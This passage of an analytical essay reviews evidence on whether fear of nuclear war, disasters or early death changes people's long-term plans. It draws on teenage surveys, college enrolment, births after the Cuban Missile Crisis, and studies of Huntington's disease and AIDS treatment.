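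About one student in ten felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war almost every day. These students were more likely than others to say that the threat had affected their plans, but Beardslee notes in an account of the same survey that they also thought more about their own future. The students who reported no fear at all showed the least interest in planning for their future, although we would expect the most frightened students to plan least if fear discouraged planning.

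The frightened students were also more likely to believe they could influence the threat. Sommers and colleagues report that among 12- and 13-year-olds, 77 percent of those who had felt no fear in the past month thought they had no influence over it, compared with 35 percent of those who felt fear almost every day.

Researchers elsewhere found much the same. In Goldenring and Doctor's California study, the most worried respondents had higher self-esteem than the others and more hope that nuclear war could be prevented. Young Finns who were confident they could help prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no possibility of change. *Thinking about the threat of nuclear war*, a paper on Ontario students in grades 7 to 13, also links worry with feeling able to influence society, although it may describe the same Toronto students.

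Much of this pattern probably comes from differences in future orientation, which is how much a person thinks about, plans for and acts on their own future. A student who often imagines life at thirty will think about careers and about what might prevent one, while a student who never thinks beyond the weekend will do neither. The Toronto students who feared war every day were also more anxious about finding work. Fear and planning would then go together even if fear discouraged planning somewhat. Surveys taken on a single day cannot show whether the frightened students would have planned even more without the nuclear threat. The results still count against the simplest form of the theory, in which the frightened teenagers are the ones who have given up on the future.

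### Concern and despair

Part of the confusion came from treating nuclear anxiety as a single attitude. Diamond and Bachman (1986), in *High school seniors and the nuclear threat, 1975-1984*, used ten years of answers to the Monitoring the Future survey to distinguish nuclear concern, which is frequent worry about the risk of nuclear war, from nuclear despair, which is the expectation of annihilation together with doubt that the human race will survive. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a thesis on American reactions to the nuclear threat in 1983, quotes their finding that the two were uncorrelated. Students who often worried about nuclear war were therefore about as likely as other students to expect the world to end.

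Seniors with high concern were also interested in government and social problems and inclined to take part in politics. Seniors with high despair had little interest in either, distrusted political institutions and were more likely to feel worthless and dissatisfied with life. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, which uses the same survey, reports that despair was also associated with acting out and several signs of poor mental health.

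In theory, only despair should shorten planning horizons, because people in despair think the danger is high and believe nobody will be left to enjoy any later benefits. Concern is closer to the state of mind in which people invest in prevention. The Toronto students who worried daily and planned a great deal seem to have been concerned, while some of the quarter who wanted to live for the present may have been in despair. Concerned and despairing people could both have answered yes to Gallup's question about the influence on planning.

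Despair may still have been a symptom of depression rather than the cause of young people's other troubles. A depressed 17-year-old is likely to expect the worst for humanity, feel worthless and lose interest in planning, and would probably do so even without nuclear weapons. To show that the threat was responsible, researchers would have had to establish that despair came before the other troubles.

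Changes over time are more informative here, since a nationwide rise in tension does not depend on any one student's mood. Diamond and Bachman found that as awareness of the threat grew between 1975 and 1984, seniors tended to decide that nuclear war was not an imminent problem rather than become fatalistic. This is compatible with the growing share who expected annihilation, since a student can believe that it will come one day but not soon. Diamond and Bachman concluded that campaigners might sway more people by stressing how soon a war could start than how much it would destroy.

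Worry about nuclear war can also be nearly universal without leading to despair. In 1983, Eric Chivian and colleagues surveyed 293 young people at two Soviet summer camps. According to Beardslee, almost 90 percent found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing or very disturbing, but 75 percent were positive about the chances of preventing it, compared with 25 percent of American students. One camp was for children whom the authorities had picked as outstanding, and almost all the children had attended official peace education, so some may have repeated what they had been taught.

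### Did only activists' children worry?

Robert Coles, a child psychiatrist at Harvard, thought researchers had greatly exaggerated children's fear of nuclear war. He had interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each and another 200 about five times each, according to The Harvard Crimson. In a speech to scientists at Los Alamos in the summer of 1984, he criticized quick interviews with children on the morning after they had seen a television drama about nuclear war. In longer conversations, he found deep worry mainly among well-off children whose parents were active in the antinuclear movement. Black children in Roxbury, a poor district of Boston, talked instead about drugs, alcohol and a future without work. If Coles was right, too few children were deeply worried for the fear to have changed the plans of a whole generation.

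The researchers' politics made the charge more plausible. Escalona had written that preventing a nuclear war was the primary task and studying its psychological effects a secondary one. The writer in the *Crimson* thought the psychiatrists' support for disarmament had led them to claim more than their evidence showed. Mack, for one, agreed that nobody should yet claim the findings were very important.

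The large surveys, however, contradict Coles on social class. In the 1982 Monitoring the Future survey, 46 percent of Black seniors and 34 percent of white seniors expected annihilation in their lifetime. Seniors who did not plan to go to college were consistently more pessimistic than those who did. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 high-school students in New Jersey, reports similar answers across economic backgrounds. Beardslee also objected that Coles had not explained how the children in the interviews were selected.

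Some evidence does favour Coles. In Escalona's study, 39 percent of poor children, excluding one Harlem group, mentioned war when they described the future, compared with 62 percent of lower-middle-class children and all of the upper-middle-class children. Harvey and colleagues cite a study from Connecticut and Massachusetts in which working-class teenagers worried more about unemployment and the economy, while better-off teenagers worried more about nuclear war.

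These results are compatible because the researchers asked in different ways. Escalona let children choose what to write about, and poorer children had more urgent subjects, such as jobs, gangs and having enough food. The Michigan researchers asked seniors whether they agreed with a statement about annihilation. Poorer students may therefore have thought about nuclear war less often while expecting it at least as much. In line with this, Escalona found that the poor children who mentioned war were no more hopeful than the others. In Diamond and Bachman's terms, concern may have been more common among the well-off and despair among the poor.

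The link between pessimism and college plans is hard to interpret. A student who expects annihilation has a reason to skip college, but a student who has bad marks or whose family cannot afford college may skip it for those reasons and also take a darker view of the world.

In the New Jersey survey, half of the students expected a major nuclear blast, but only a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States, and a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast. The last figure is the most relevant to long-term plans, because someone deciding whether to train as a doctor should care most about their own chance of dying.

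Coles made one further point that no opinion survey could answer. Whatever children said about the bomb, they carried on with their usual activities.

### What the young people did

In 1986, Beardslee wrote that there was little evidence of how these attitudes affected behaviour and that researchers had not studied the effects young people reported. In one set of interviews with 31 Boston teenagers, some planned to move away from cities because of the threat and a few had decided not to have children. At that age, neither decision requires them to give anything up, and both are easy to reverse.

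Daniel Offer and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour when they interviewed 356 high-school students in the Chicago area in 1983–84. About a fifth of the students raised nuclear war or nuclear energy as a problem facing the world. The researchers found no difference between these students and the rest in drug abuse, delinquency or how well they coped. If worry about the future made teenagers live for the moment, this group should have had more trouble with drugs and the law. But naming nuclear war as a world problem shows concern, not necessarily despair, so the result does not show how students in despair behaved.

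*Adolescents' concerns of the nuclear threat*, a thesis from Texas Tech University, tests Escalona's idea that the threat would keep adolescents from growing up, using a sample of 214 students from ninth grade to the first year of college. Those with high nuclear anxiety seemed to have no more difficulty than others in reaching a settled identity, which psychologists judge by whether a person has explored the options and committed to things such as an occupation and a set of beliefs. They scored higher on a scale of sensation-seeking, as one would expect if they were living for the moment. But that scale measures a taste for excitement, not what people have given up to get it. The part of the anxiety index that predicted high sensation-seeking scores was the emotional one, so some students may simply have had stronger feelings about everything.

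Many teenagers seem to have kept the world's prospects separate from their own. In *Legacy of insecurity, a reservoir of hope*, a thesis on 270 volunteers from three high schools in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, most students thought that a nuclear war was probable in their lifetime and that nobody would survive it. Most were also eagerly optimistic about their personal futures. But the published version, *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war* (Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger, 1987), reports that the students who felt most threatened were more pessimistic about both the world and themselves. Still, a student who leaves nuclear war out when imagining their own life is unlikely to plan a career around it.

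For *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (2004), Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues questioned about 1,500 pupils at ten Finnish high schools in the weeks before the Gulf War of 1991, and analysed follow-up answers from 626 of them as adults in 1995. Of those who had feared nuclear war at least once a week, 42 percent had symptoms at follow-up that suggested a common mental disorder such as anxiety or depression, compared with 24 percent of those who had not feared it at all. After the researchers allowed for the pupils' general anxiety and ways of coping, weekly fear was still associated with about twice the odds of a disorder.

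The fear came before the symptoms, so it could have caused them, but Poikolainen and colleagues also thought it might be an early sign of an existing vulnerability. In 1990–91 they had asked the pupils how meaningful and manageable their own future seemed, and the answers did not help predict who would later have symptoms. They did not examine whether the fearful pupils left education earlier or chose different careers. Poor mental health could have led to either, even among people who still intended to plan far ahead.

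After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, nearly half of the Czech university students in *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* were concerned about a nuclear accident. Nearly a quarter said they had started to prepare, for example by finding the nearest bomb shelter, storing food and fuel or buying protective equipment. People who do this expect to survive, so their preparations are more like precautionary saving than living for today.

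### College enrolment in the 1980s

A growing share of young Americans went to college from 1976 to 1990, whereas the share should have fallen if despair had made their generation give up on long-term plans. In official figures, about 49 percent of those who finished high school in 1976 were in college that October. The share was about 51 percent in 1982, when, according to Powell, the American public's expectations of nuclear war peaked. It reached about 58 percent in 1985 and 60 percent in 1990.

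These figures show that young people did not abandon education in large numbers, but fear could still have kept some away. Graduates' pay rose relative to other people's during the 1980s, the recession of 1981–82 made it harder to find work straight after school, and more young women were preparing for careers. These changes could easily have raised enrolment by more than any amount fear may have reduced it.

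A moderate effect of fear would also be too small to see in enrolment figures. Between 1976 and 1982, the share of seniors who expected annihilation in their lifetime rose by about 14 percentage points. If each additional senior who expected it had become 20 points less likely to go to college, the enrolment rate would have fallen by less than 3 points, and it sometimes changed by that much from one year to the next. A better test would compare individuals. The Michigan researchers continue to send questionnaires to some members of each class after they leave school, so researchers could check whether seniors who expected annihilation in 1982 completed less education than classmates with the same marks, family background and mental health. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

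Even students who literally believed that they faced annihilation would often have had good reason to go to college. Suppose that a student gives up four years of pay at 18 in order to earn more until 65, and discounts future pay at an ordinary rate of 3 percent a year. Leaving tuition aside, college is worthwhile if graduates earn at least 17 percent more than people who start work after high school. If the student also sees an even chance of annihilation within 55 years, a risk of about 1.25 percent a year, graduates have to earn at least 22 percent more. American graduates in the early 1980s earned roughly 40 percent more, so this student should still enrol. If the student sees an even chance of annihilation within ten years, the required premium rises to 49 percent, and taking a job makes more sense. Applying to college was therefore consistent with believing that the end would come in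 one's lifetime, but not soon.

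## Births in the Cuban Missile Crisis and in later periods of fear

Having a child commits parents for about twenty years, so couples who expect the world to end soon have a reason not to have one. Births also leave much better records than young people's career plans. Registrars count births by state and month, and researchers can count back nine months to estimate when conception occurred. If they know when people were afraid, they can check what couples did at the time without relying on polls.

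### October 1962

On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy told Americans on television that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. Six days later, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove them. Children conceived in those six days were due around the third week of July 1963.

Raschky and Wang (2012), in *Reproductive Behaviour at the End of the World*, used difference-in-differences to compare births across American states. They assumed that the risk of dying was highest in states close to Cuba or with many military installations. If fear changed couples' behavior, births about nine months after the crisis should have changed more in those states than elsewhere.

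*Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) reports nearly 0.2 extra children per thousand women in Florida, the state nearest to Cuba. American women aged 15 to 44 were having about 9 children per thousand each month, so this is roughly 2 percent of one month's births. Florida had about a million women of that age, so the increase was about 200 babies. If couples conceived all of them during the six days of public alarm, conceptions in those days must have risen by about a tenth.

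Raschky and Wang found that the Cuban Missile Crisis had no effect on fertility nationally, on average, but that births surged eight to ten months later in states that were closer to Cuba or had more installations. The military historian Lawrence (2018) quotes their summary of these results in *We Will Bury You, Part Dva*.

The 2012 working paper reports that births rose in states closer to Cuba, while the journal version, *Reproductive behaviour at the end of the world* (2017), reports that they fell in states farther away. Both versions report a rise in births in states with more military installations.

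The two statements about distance may well describe the same result. A difference-in-differences comparison removes anything that happened in every state at once. The invented figures below show three histories that would produce the same estimate.

| Change in births per thousand women | Near Cuba | Far from Cuba | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples near Cuba conceived more children | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
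| Couples far from Cuba put off having children | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both happened | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

We cannot tell from the lack of an average effect which history is right. Suppose that a tenth of American women lived in the states near Cuba. The national figure would rise by 0.02 in the first case and fall by 0.18 in the second and 0.08 in the third. Even the largest of these changes is only 2 percent of a month's births. To detect it, researchers would have to know how many children Americans would have had without the crisis, and the birth rate was already falling. According to the CDC, the American public health agency, it fell from 21.7 births per thousand people in 1963 to 21.0 in 1964, or about 3 percent.

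Distance from Cuba is also an imperfect measure of danger. The Canadian prime minister said on the day of Kennedy's speech that the bases threatened most of the cities of North America, and Soviet bombers could have reached the northern states without bases in Cuba. Florida was also unusual that autumn in other ways. The army was assembling an invasion force there, which included Lawrence's father, and such deployments separate some couples and give others a reason to have sex before they part. Well over 100,000 Cuban refugees had settled in the state since 1959, and the crisis cut off the flights that brought them. Any of these changes could have changed Florida's births by 2 percent.

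### Why fear might produce more children

Raschky and Wang attribute a rise in births near Cuba to a shortened planning horizon. People who think they are about to die "discount future at an extremely high rate", so they have sex without worrying about a pregnancy whose consequences they do not expect to see. The 2017 version also explains the fall elsewhere. People who expect to survive a catastrophe put off having children to avoid raising them in its aftermath, which is the family equivalent of precautionary saving.

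On this account, a shorter planning horizon can raise the number of births, even though we would expect it to make people plan fewer children. Births in July 1963 may reflect contraceptive use in October 1962 more than anyone's hopes for the 1980s. Only some American women were using the pill then, about two years after it went on sale, and abortion was illegal in nearly all circumstances.

The two-part explanation requires births to have risen near Cuba and fallen far away, but the comparison shows only that births near Cuba rose relative to those farther away. If births fell far from Cuba and did not change near it, nobody discounted the future more than usual, and the study is evidence of caution.

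Any rise in births near Cuba could also have other explanations. Reviewing this research in *The far-reaching effects of bombing on fertility in mid-20th century Japan*, Inoue and Igarashi (2023) describe two from psychology. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death hold more tightly to traditional values, such as raising a family. According to attachment theory, frightened couples seek closeness. Neither explanation requires that people stopped caring about the future, and the first implies that they cared about it more.

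It is also unclear whether many Americans expected to die that week. Burdekin and Siklos cite Gallup polls from around then in which 59 percent thought Cuba was a threat to world peace but few saw much danger of war. Share prices fell by about 7 percent and had mostly recovered by the time Khrushchev backed down.

Stories of baby booms nine months after a dramatic event deserve suspicion. The best known concerns the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States. *Why We Don't Expect a Baby Boom After 9/11*, an article from the Population Reference Bureau, says that the blackout had no effect on births. It explains that such stories survive because, on any date, at least one hospital in any large area will report an unusually high number of births. Comparing fifty states reduces this problem but does not remove it, especially when the effect is 2 percent and the event happened only once.

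In their own study, which had more variation in its data, Inoue and Igarashi compared birth rates in 1935 and 1947 in Japanese towns and villages that American bombers had spared but that were close to bombed cities. Births after the war were higher within 15 kilometres of heavily bombed cities and lower near cities that had only minor raids. The researchers also used the bombers' flight path to separate places where people had been very frightened from places where they had not, and found that intense fear raised births after the war.

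Frightened couples could have produced this result by waiting until the bombing was over to have the children they had always wanted. A lasting attachment to family life could also explain it. Data on births during the war would help to decide between the two explanations, but the comparison includes only one year before the war and one after it.

### The baby boom

Most Americans who feared nuclear war in the 1950s could not put off having children until the danger passed, because it lasted for most of their childbearing years. They had more children than their parents' generation. American births peaked in 1957, at about 3.7 children per woman, when the Doomsday Clock stood at two minutes to midnight. By 1976, with the clock much further from midnight, the birth rate had fallen to about 1.7 children per woman. Anyone who replaced saving with births in Slemrod's regression might conclude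 that fear of nuclear war raises the birth rate.

Works in Progress' *Understanding the Baby Boom* (2023) notes that women had more children over their whole lives, so they were not simply having them earlier. American women born in 1930, who were 15 when the bomb fell on Hiroshima and in their early thirties during the Cuban crisis, had three children on average.

These births are hard to reconcile with what many Americans told pollsters. Someone who sees an even chance of a fatal war within ten years, and the same risk in the ten years after that, must think a newborn has one chance in four of reaching the age of 20. Either few parents believed this, or they did not see it as a reason to remain childless. The second explanation is quite possible, because much of what parents enjoy about children comes in the first few years. The decision to have a child therefore depends less on the distant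 future than the decision to pay into a pension. Couples in the 1950s were also under strong social pressure to have a family.

The baby boom therefore shows that widespread expectation of catastrophe is not enough to make a society stop having children, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. If fear prevented one birth in twenty, the peak without it would have been 3.9 children per woman instead of 3.7, and the national figures alone would not reveal the difference.

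Other causes were large enough to hide such an effect. The boom began in the mid-1930s, before the atomic bomb existed. Between 1936 and 1956, American deaths in childbirth fell from 51 to under 3 per 10,000 births, and births increased most in the states with the largest improvements. An analysis cited by Works in Progress attributes 58 percent of the rise in family size to safer childbirth. Housing also became easier to get. *From Bust to Boom* (Bellou, Cardia and Lewis, 2025) traces both the boom and the 1960s decline in births to how badly the Great Depression had hit each county.

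Uncertainty about income did affect births. In *Economic Uncertainty and Fertility Cycles*, Chabferret and Gobbi compared American women from different states and generations and found that those who lived with more volatile income growth had considerably fewer children over their lives. Incomes became steadier after the Depression, which helps to explain the baby boom. Parents could well have felt secure in their jobs while fearing war, and their job security seems to have influenced family size more.

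Isolating the effect of nuclear fear would require a population that shared the other influences on birth rates but not the fear. New Zealand was far from any likely target and had a larger baby boom than the United States, which fits the theory that fear reduced births. But Canada, which lay under the route of Soviet bombers, also had a larger boom than the United States. The American Amish, a religious community that avoids electricity, had little access to radio or television and probably heard less about the bomb than their neighbours. If fear led other Americans to have fewer children, the Amish boom should have been bigger. According to Works in Progress, it was about the same size. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because the Amish also lacked the washing machines and refrigerators that made large families easier for everyone else.

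### Births after disasters

Researchers have studied births after natural and industrial disasters far more often than births under a threat of war. *Human fertility after a disaster* (Lee, Batyra and colleagues, 2023) reviews 50 studies of 24 disasters, from a measles outbreak in Iceland in 1882 to COVID-19, but excludes wars. Of the 108 effects these studies reported, 77 were falls in births and 26 were rises.

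The pattern depends on the type of disaster. The table shows the main results of the studies.

| Type of disaster | Births fell | No change | Births rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreaks | 42 | 0 | 9 |
| Physical disasters, such as storms and earthquakes | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Technological disasters, such as Chernobyl | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The evidence for a general fall is weaker than it appears from these counts. Birth rates have been declining in most countries for decades, so births will often be lower after a disaster than before it, even if the disaster had no effect. Of the 46 effects that were adjusted for such trends, 59 percent were negative, which could easily be chance.

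Lee and colleagues also noticed that estimates tend to be larger for smaller areas. After the Zika epidemic, which caused brain damage in unborn children, one study found a 25 percent fall in births in north-eastern Brazil. Another found a 7.7 percent fall in the country's 36 largest cities, and two studies of wider areas found falls of a little under 2 percent. One possible reason is that journals rarely publish regional studies that find no effect. The same bias may affect a study that finds no effect of the Cuban crisis on births in the United States as a whole but a rise in Florida.

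The Zika epidemic most closely resembles what couples would face if they expected to survive a catastrophe and raise a child in its aftermath. Couples during the epidemic had a specific reason to fear for a baby conceived that year, but could expect the danger to pass. Researchers attributed falls in births after technological disasters more often to physical causes, such as infertility and miscarriage, than to people's choices, so a fall in births after a reactor accident is not necessarily a sign of fear.

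Births can also rise because people are planning for the future. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, mothers who had lost children were more likely to have another, and childless women in the places with the most deaths started families sooner, according to Quartz's *The surprising history of the “disaster baby boom” legend*. These women were rebuilding families and communities. But another study that Lee and colleagues include found that births fell steeply in the regions the tsunami hit hardest.

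Couples may make up for some missing births later. Kearney and Levine, in *The US COVID-19 Baby Bust and Rebound*, counted nearly 100,000 fewer American births than expected between August 2020 and February 2021, about 5 percent of the total for those months, before births recovered. Some of the missing children would have been conceived before the pandemic began, so fear of the virus cannot explain all of the drop. Births do not always recover. *Fertility responses to tropical cyclones* (2025), which tracks individual Australians over time, reports a substantial fall in births after the most severe category of cyclone and none after weaker ones. It found no delayed effects, so no later rise replaced the missing births.

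These people had lived through a disaster, and many had lost homes, incomes or relatives, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what people do when they only expect a disaster.

### Climate change and an uncertain world

Since about 2010, births have fallen in many rich countries, and fear of the future has become a popular explanation. An essay from the Economic Hardship Reporting Project (2026), an American journalism organisation, points out that births are falling in countries with generous family benefits and in countries with very few, among both people who struggle for money and salaried graduates. It concludes that the common factor is young people's sense that the future is too uncertain for parenthood. But young people in these countries also spend longer in education, marry later and have reliable contraception, so the argument needs direct evidence.

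The University of Padua's *Few children?* (2026) describes an experiment in Italy, Germany, the United States and Argentina. Researchers from Padua and Bocconi University in Milan showed more than 8,000 people aged 20 to 44 descriptions of imaginary couples, two at a time, and asked which of the two would decide to have a child. The descriptions varied the couple's income, housing, childcare and division of housework, as well as the outlook for the climate, the economy, democracy and international peace.

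Income and secure housing mattered most in all four countries. A stable outlook for the wider world mattered almost as much, while childcare and a fair division of housework mattered less. Germans gave particular weight to war and threats to democracy, and Argentines to the economy and the climate. Americans were less sensitive to international conflict than people in the other three countries.

The researchers controlled which features each couple had, so the answers show that the state of the world itself affected people's judgements. In an ordinary survey, pessimists may want fewer children for some other reason. But the respondents were judging strangers, and the descriptions drew their attention to war and climate change as they chose. Real couples may be thinking about other things, such as the rent. Respondents also had to choose one couple even if they thought that both or neither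 would have a child, so their answers rank situations but do not show how many fewer births there would be in the worse one.

Most research on climate fear also measures intentions to have children rather than births. *From conception to care*, a 2025 review of 59 studies, reports that people who worry about the climate tend to want fewer children and more often intend to have none, especially in Europe. Knowing about climate change does not seem to be enough to change these intentions. In *The Impact of Climate Change Awareness on Fertility Intentions in Palestinian Society*, awareness was related to intentions only through how threatened people felt, and an earlier Swedish study also found no direct effect of awareness.

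Even if climate fear reduces births, shorter planning horizons may not be the reason. Someone who decides against a child because of what that child might face in 2080 is considering harm more than fifty years away. Others may forgo children to protect the climate. *The role of climate change anxiety in shaping childrearing intentions*, a study from British Columbia, mentions the argument that having fewer children is among the most effective things a person can do for the environment. People who act on that argument give up something now for benefits that will come mostly after they die. Only those who remain childless because they see no point in starting anything long-term fit the shortened-horizon theory, and surveys of how worried people are do not distinguish them from the others.

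Exposure to a changing climate has small effects on whether and when people want children. In *The complex relationship between climate anomalies and reproductive attitudes and practices*, a study of 820,746 women in poorer countries, women who had just lived through an unusually hot year had 4 percent lower odds of wanting a child than other women, but 2 percent higher odds of wanting one within two years. If heat had made women postpone children, the odds of wanting one within two years should have fallen.

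People's intentions to have children don't reliably predict births. In *Determinants of fertility intentions in a low-fertility region of Central Europe*, a survey of 1,092 people in western Poland, 32 percent said the war in Ukraine influenced their decisions about children. Yet respondents still wanted 1.84 children on average, while Polish women are now having about 1.1. Fear of war may explain part of that gap, but so may housing, money or the lack of a partner. PRB's *Why Americans Are Delaying Parenthood*, which summarises four recent studies, concludes that whether Americans have children depends less on whether they want them in the long run than on whether they feel ready and think their circumstances are right in the short run.

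Couples who wait three years for a calmer world may still have two children, but the yearly birth rate falls while they wait, just as it would if they had decided to stop at one. Researchers can tell the difference only when women reach their mid-forties, which for women who are 25 today means the mid-2040s. Couples who wait can also end up childless without choosing to, because the chance of conceiving declines with age.

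In the early 1980s, some young people said they would not bring children into a world with nuclear weapons. American women who were teenagers then are now past their childbearing years, and they had about two children each.

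## People who learn they may die early: Huntington's disease and AIDS treatment

Studies of disease and medicine have better comparison groups than studies of the nuclear threat. A gene, a new drug or safer childbirth changes the life expectancy of some people but not of others in the same country and year, so researchers can check whether the two groups plan differently.

### Huntington's disease and education

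Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that gradually damages movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and patients die about twenty years later. There is no cure. The child of one affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill.

Chance divides people who grew up with the same risk of Huntington's disease into carriers and non-carriers. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that carriers, who learned their status from symptoms or a genetic test, completed less education and job training than non-carriers. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, meaning that people with a 10 percent shorter expected life were about 10 percent less likely to attend college. An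 earlier version gave a lower figure, 0.40, for completing college. The two groups also differed in how they looked after their health.

The mutation may also have kept people out of college by making them ill. Problems with thinking and mood can appear ten or twenty years before the involuntary movements that mark the disease, so a carrier whose movements begin at 38 may already find it hard to study at 20. *Higher educational attainment in Huntington disease families* (Vazquez, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covered 14,392 adults with one affected parent and found a difference even at secondary school. Of those with a normal gene, 89 percent had finished upper-secondary education. After adjustment for age, region and other factors, people with the full mutation had 16 percent lower odds of finishing, which would bring that share to about 87 percent. Among the few with the longest form of the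 mutation, which brings on the disease earliest, the odds were 83 percent lower.

Hardly any teenagers take the genetic test, so few of these people can have left school because of a positive result. Early illness probably explains part of the difference in college attendance too. Having a sick parent also disrupts schooling. People whose parent fell ill at 45 or later had more than twice the odds of finishing compared with those whose parent fell ill before 25. But this affects the comparison between carriers and non-carriers less, because both grow up with sick parents.

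### Living with an untested risk

Most people at risk of Huntington's disease choose not to find out whether they carry the mutation that causes it. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey used a ten-year study of 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada. None had taken the genetic test when they joined, and only about 7 percent took it during the study, although the laboratory charged just $200 to $300. About every nine months, an investigator examined participants for signs of the disease and asked how likely they thought they were to carry the mutation.

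Participants with few signs of the disease put their chance of carrying the mutation at about 40 percent on average, not far below the true 50 percent. As the signs accumulated and the true chance approached 100 percent, the average estimate rose only to a little over 50 percent. Of the untested people whom investigators considered certain to have the disease, 11 percent said they had no chance of carrying the mutation.

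These beliefs matched their behaviour. People who knew they were carriers were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they were not. They also divorced and made major financial changes more often. If untested people had planned according to their actual risk, they should have fallen between these two groups. Instead, they behaved almost exactly like people who knew they were free of the disease, even when their symptoms implied a risk above 90 percent. The only exception was some sign of earlier retirement among those at the highest risk.

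Known carriers were also more likely to have a pregnancy, although the sample was very small. Oster and colleagues suggest that people who expect to die early may have their children sooner. If so, a shorter horizon could temporarily raise births, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

To explain why untested people carry on as if they were healthy, Oster and colleagues use a model in which people get satisfaction from looking forward to a good future. Someone who has not taken the test can believe that they are healthy and enjoy that prospect, but will then make plans that turn out badly if they are ill. Suppose that a healthy life with suitable plans is worth 1, a life with the disease and suitable plans is worth 0, and unsuitable plans cost Φ in either case. Let δ be the weight of looking forward to the future relative to living through it. The person does best to believe that they are healthy,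 and to act on that belief, until the true risk reaches

0.5 + δ(1 + Φ) / (4Φ)

With invented values of 0.4 for δ and 0.5 for Φ, the person changes plans only when the risk passes 80 percent, whereas someone who gets no satisfaction from anticipation would change them at 50 percent. A positive test would end the comforting belief, so avoiding the test can be sensible in this model.

### AIDS treatment in Malawi

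In rural Malawi, people without a diagnosis changed their plans when their risk of dying fell. In 2004, the government began to provide free antiretroviral therapy, which slows the progression of AIDS. *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, by Baranov and Kohler, covers three districts where clinics began offering the therapy shortly before 2008. The median distance to treatment there fell from 27 kilometres to about 9. Most people travelled on foot, by bicycle or by hitching a lift, so a few kilometres made a large difference.

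Baranov and Kohler used difference-in-differences. They followed the same people through surveys in 2006, 2008 and 2010 and compared changes among those near a clinic with changes among those farther away. The table shows the estimated effect of living about 6 kilometres closer to a clinic.

| Outcome | Effect by 2010 |
|---|---|
| Share of people with any savings | up 10 percentage points, from a starting level of 22% |
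| Total cash savings | up about 50% |
| Spending on each child's education | up about $2.50 a quarter, or 80% of the average |
| Children's completed schooling | up 0.3 years |
| Spending on children's clothes | no clear change |
| Earnings | no clear change |

Families that had simply become richer should also have spent more on clothes. The recovery of sick people can't explain most of the results either, because only about 4 percent of respondents had tested positive for HIV, and saving rose at least as much among those who had tested negative. The increase in education spending was 30 percent smaller among those who had tested negative and no longer statistically significant, but the estimate for completed schooling already leaves out the children of HIV-positive parents.

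The survey's interviewers also asked respondents to estimate their chance of dying within five years by dividing ten beans between two plates. In 2006, the average answer was 39 percent, whereas the true risk for people in their late thirties was about 10 percent. Half of the respondents attended at least three funerals a month, which may help explain why they overestimated the danger.

A 39 percent risk over five years works out to 9.4 percent a year, which is higher than the 6.7 percent implied by an even chance of nuclear war within ten years. Yet these people still put money into their children's schooling. As with the Americans who told pollsters that war was likely, the level of risk they stated was a poor guide to how they lived, but changes in that level were more informative. Living 6 kilometres closer to treatment added about six years to the life that people expected, and saving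 and schooling also rose.

The size of the effect on saving is uncertain. Baranov and Kohler estimate that living 6 kilometres closer to a clinic raised the saving rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. That works out at more than half a point for each extra year of expected life, but they report 0.2 points. They had no savings data from before 2006, so they could not check directly whether people near the clinics were already starting to save more, although estimates based on earlier earnings and possessions showed no such trend. They counted only cash and similar savings, and people near the clinics had slightly fewer possessions by the end, so some may have kept cash instead of buying goods.

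People living near AIDS treatment may have saved more because they felt less anxious and worked more, as well as because they expected to live longer. In related work, Baranov and Kohler found that people near treatment had better mental health and spent more time on their farms.

A change in belief may also have to last before it affects saving. Baranov and Kohler cite research by Rebecca Thornton on people who learned their HIV status. The news changed their beliefs about whether they were infected, but only briefly, and Thornton found no effect on their savings. Fear of war that rises and falls with the headlines may have similarly little effect on retirement saving.

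### Safer childbirth in Sri Lanka

AIDS and Huntington's both disrupt families before they kill, whereas the risk of dying in childbirth does not make schoolgirls ill and threatens only women. In *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney studied Sri Lanka, where maternal deaths fell from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 births between 1946 and 1953 as the government expanded free health care. They tested whether girls' education rose more relative to boys' in the districts where maternal deaths fell fastest.

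The improvement in Sri Lanka added 1.5 years to the time a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before 65. Girls' schooling rose by 0.17 years, or 0.11 years for each extra year of life expectancy. A similar comparison of girls and boys in Malawi gave an imprecise estimate of 0.12 years. A 10 percent increase in life expectancy in Sri Lanka raised education by 6 to 10 percent, close to the Huntington's estimate for college attendance. Early illness cannot explain the Sri Lankan result, which makes it more likely that life expectancy accounts for at least part of the difference among people at risk of Huntington's.

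Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney had no data on what Sri Lankan families believed. But women had five children on average, so at the old risk a woman had about a 9 percent chance of dying in childbirth over her lifetime. Families probably noticed when such a large danger almost disappeared. The decline in the number of girls who lost their mothers was too small to explain the gain in schooling.

### From one person's death to everyone's

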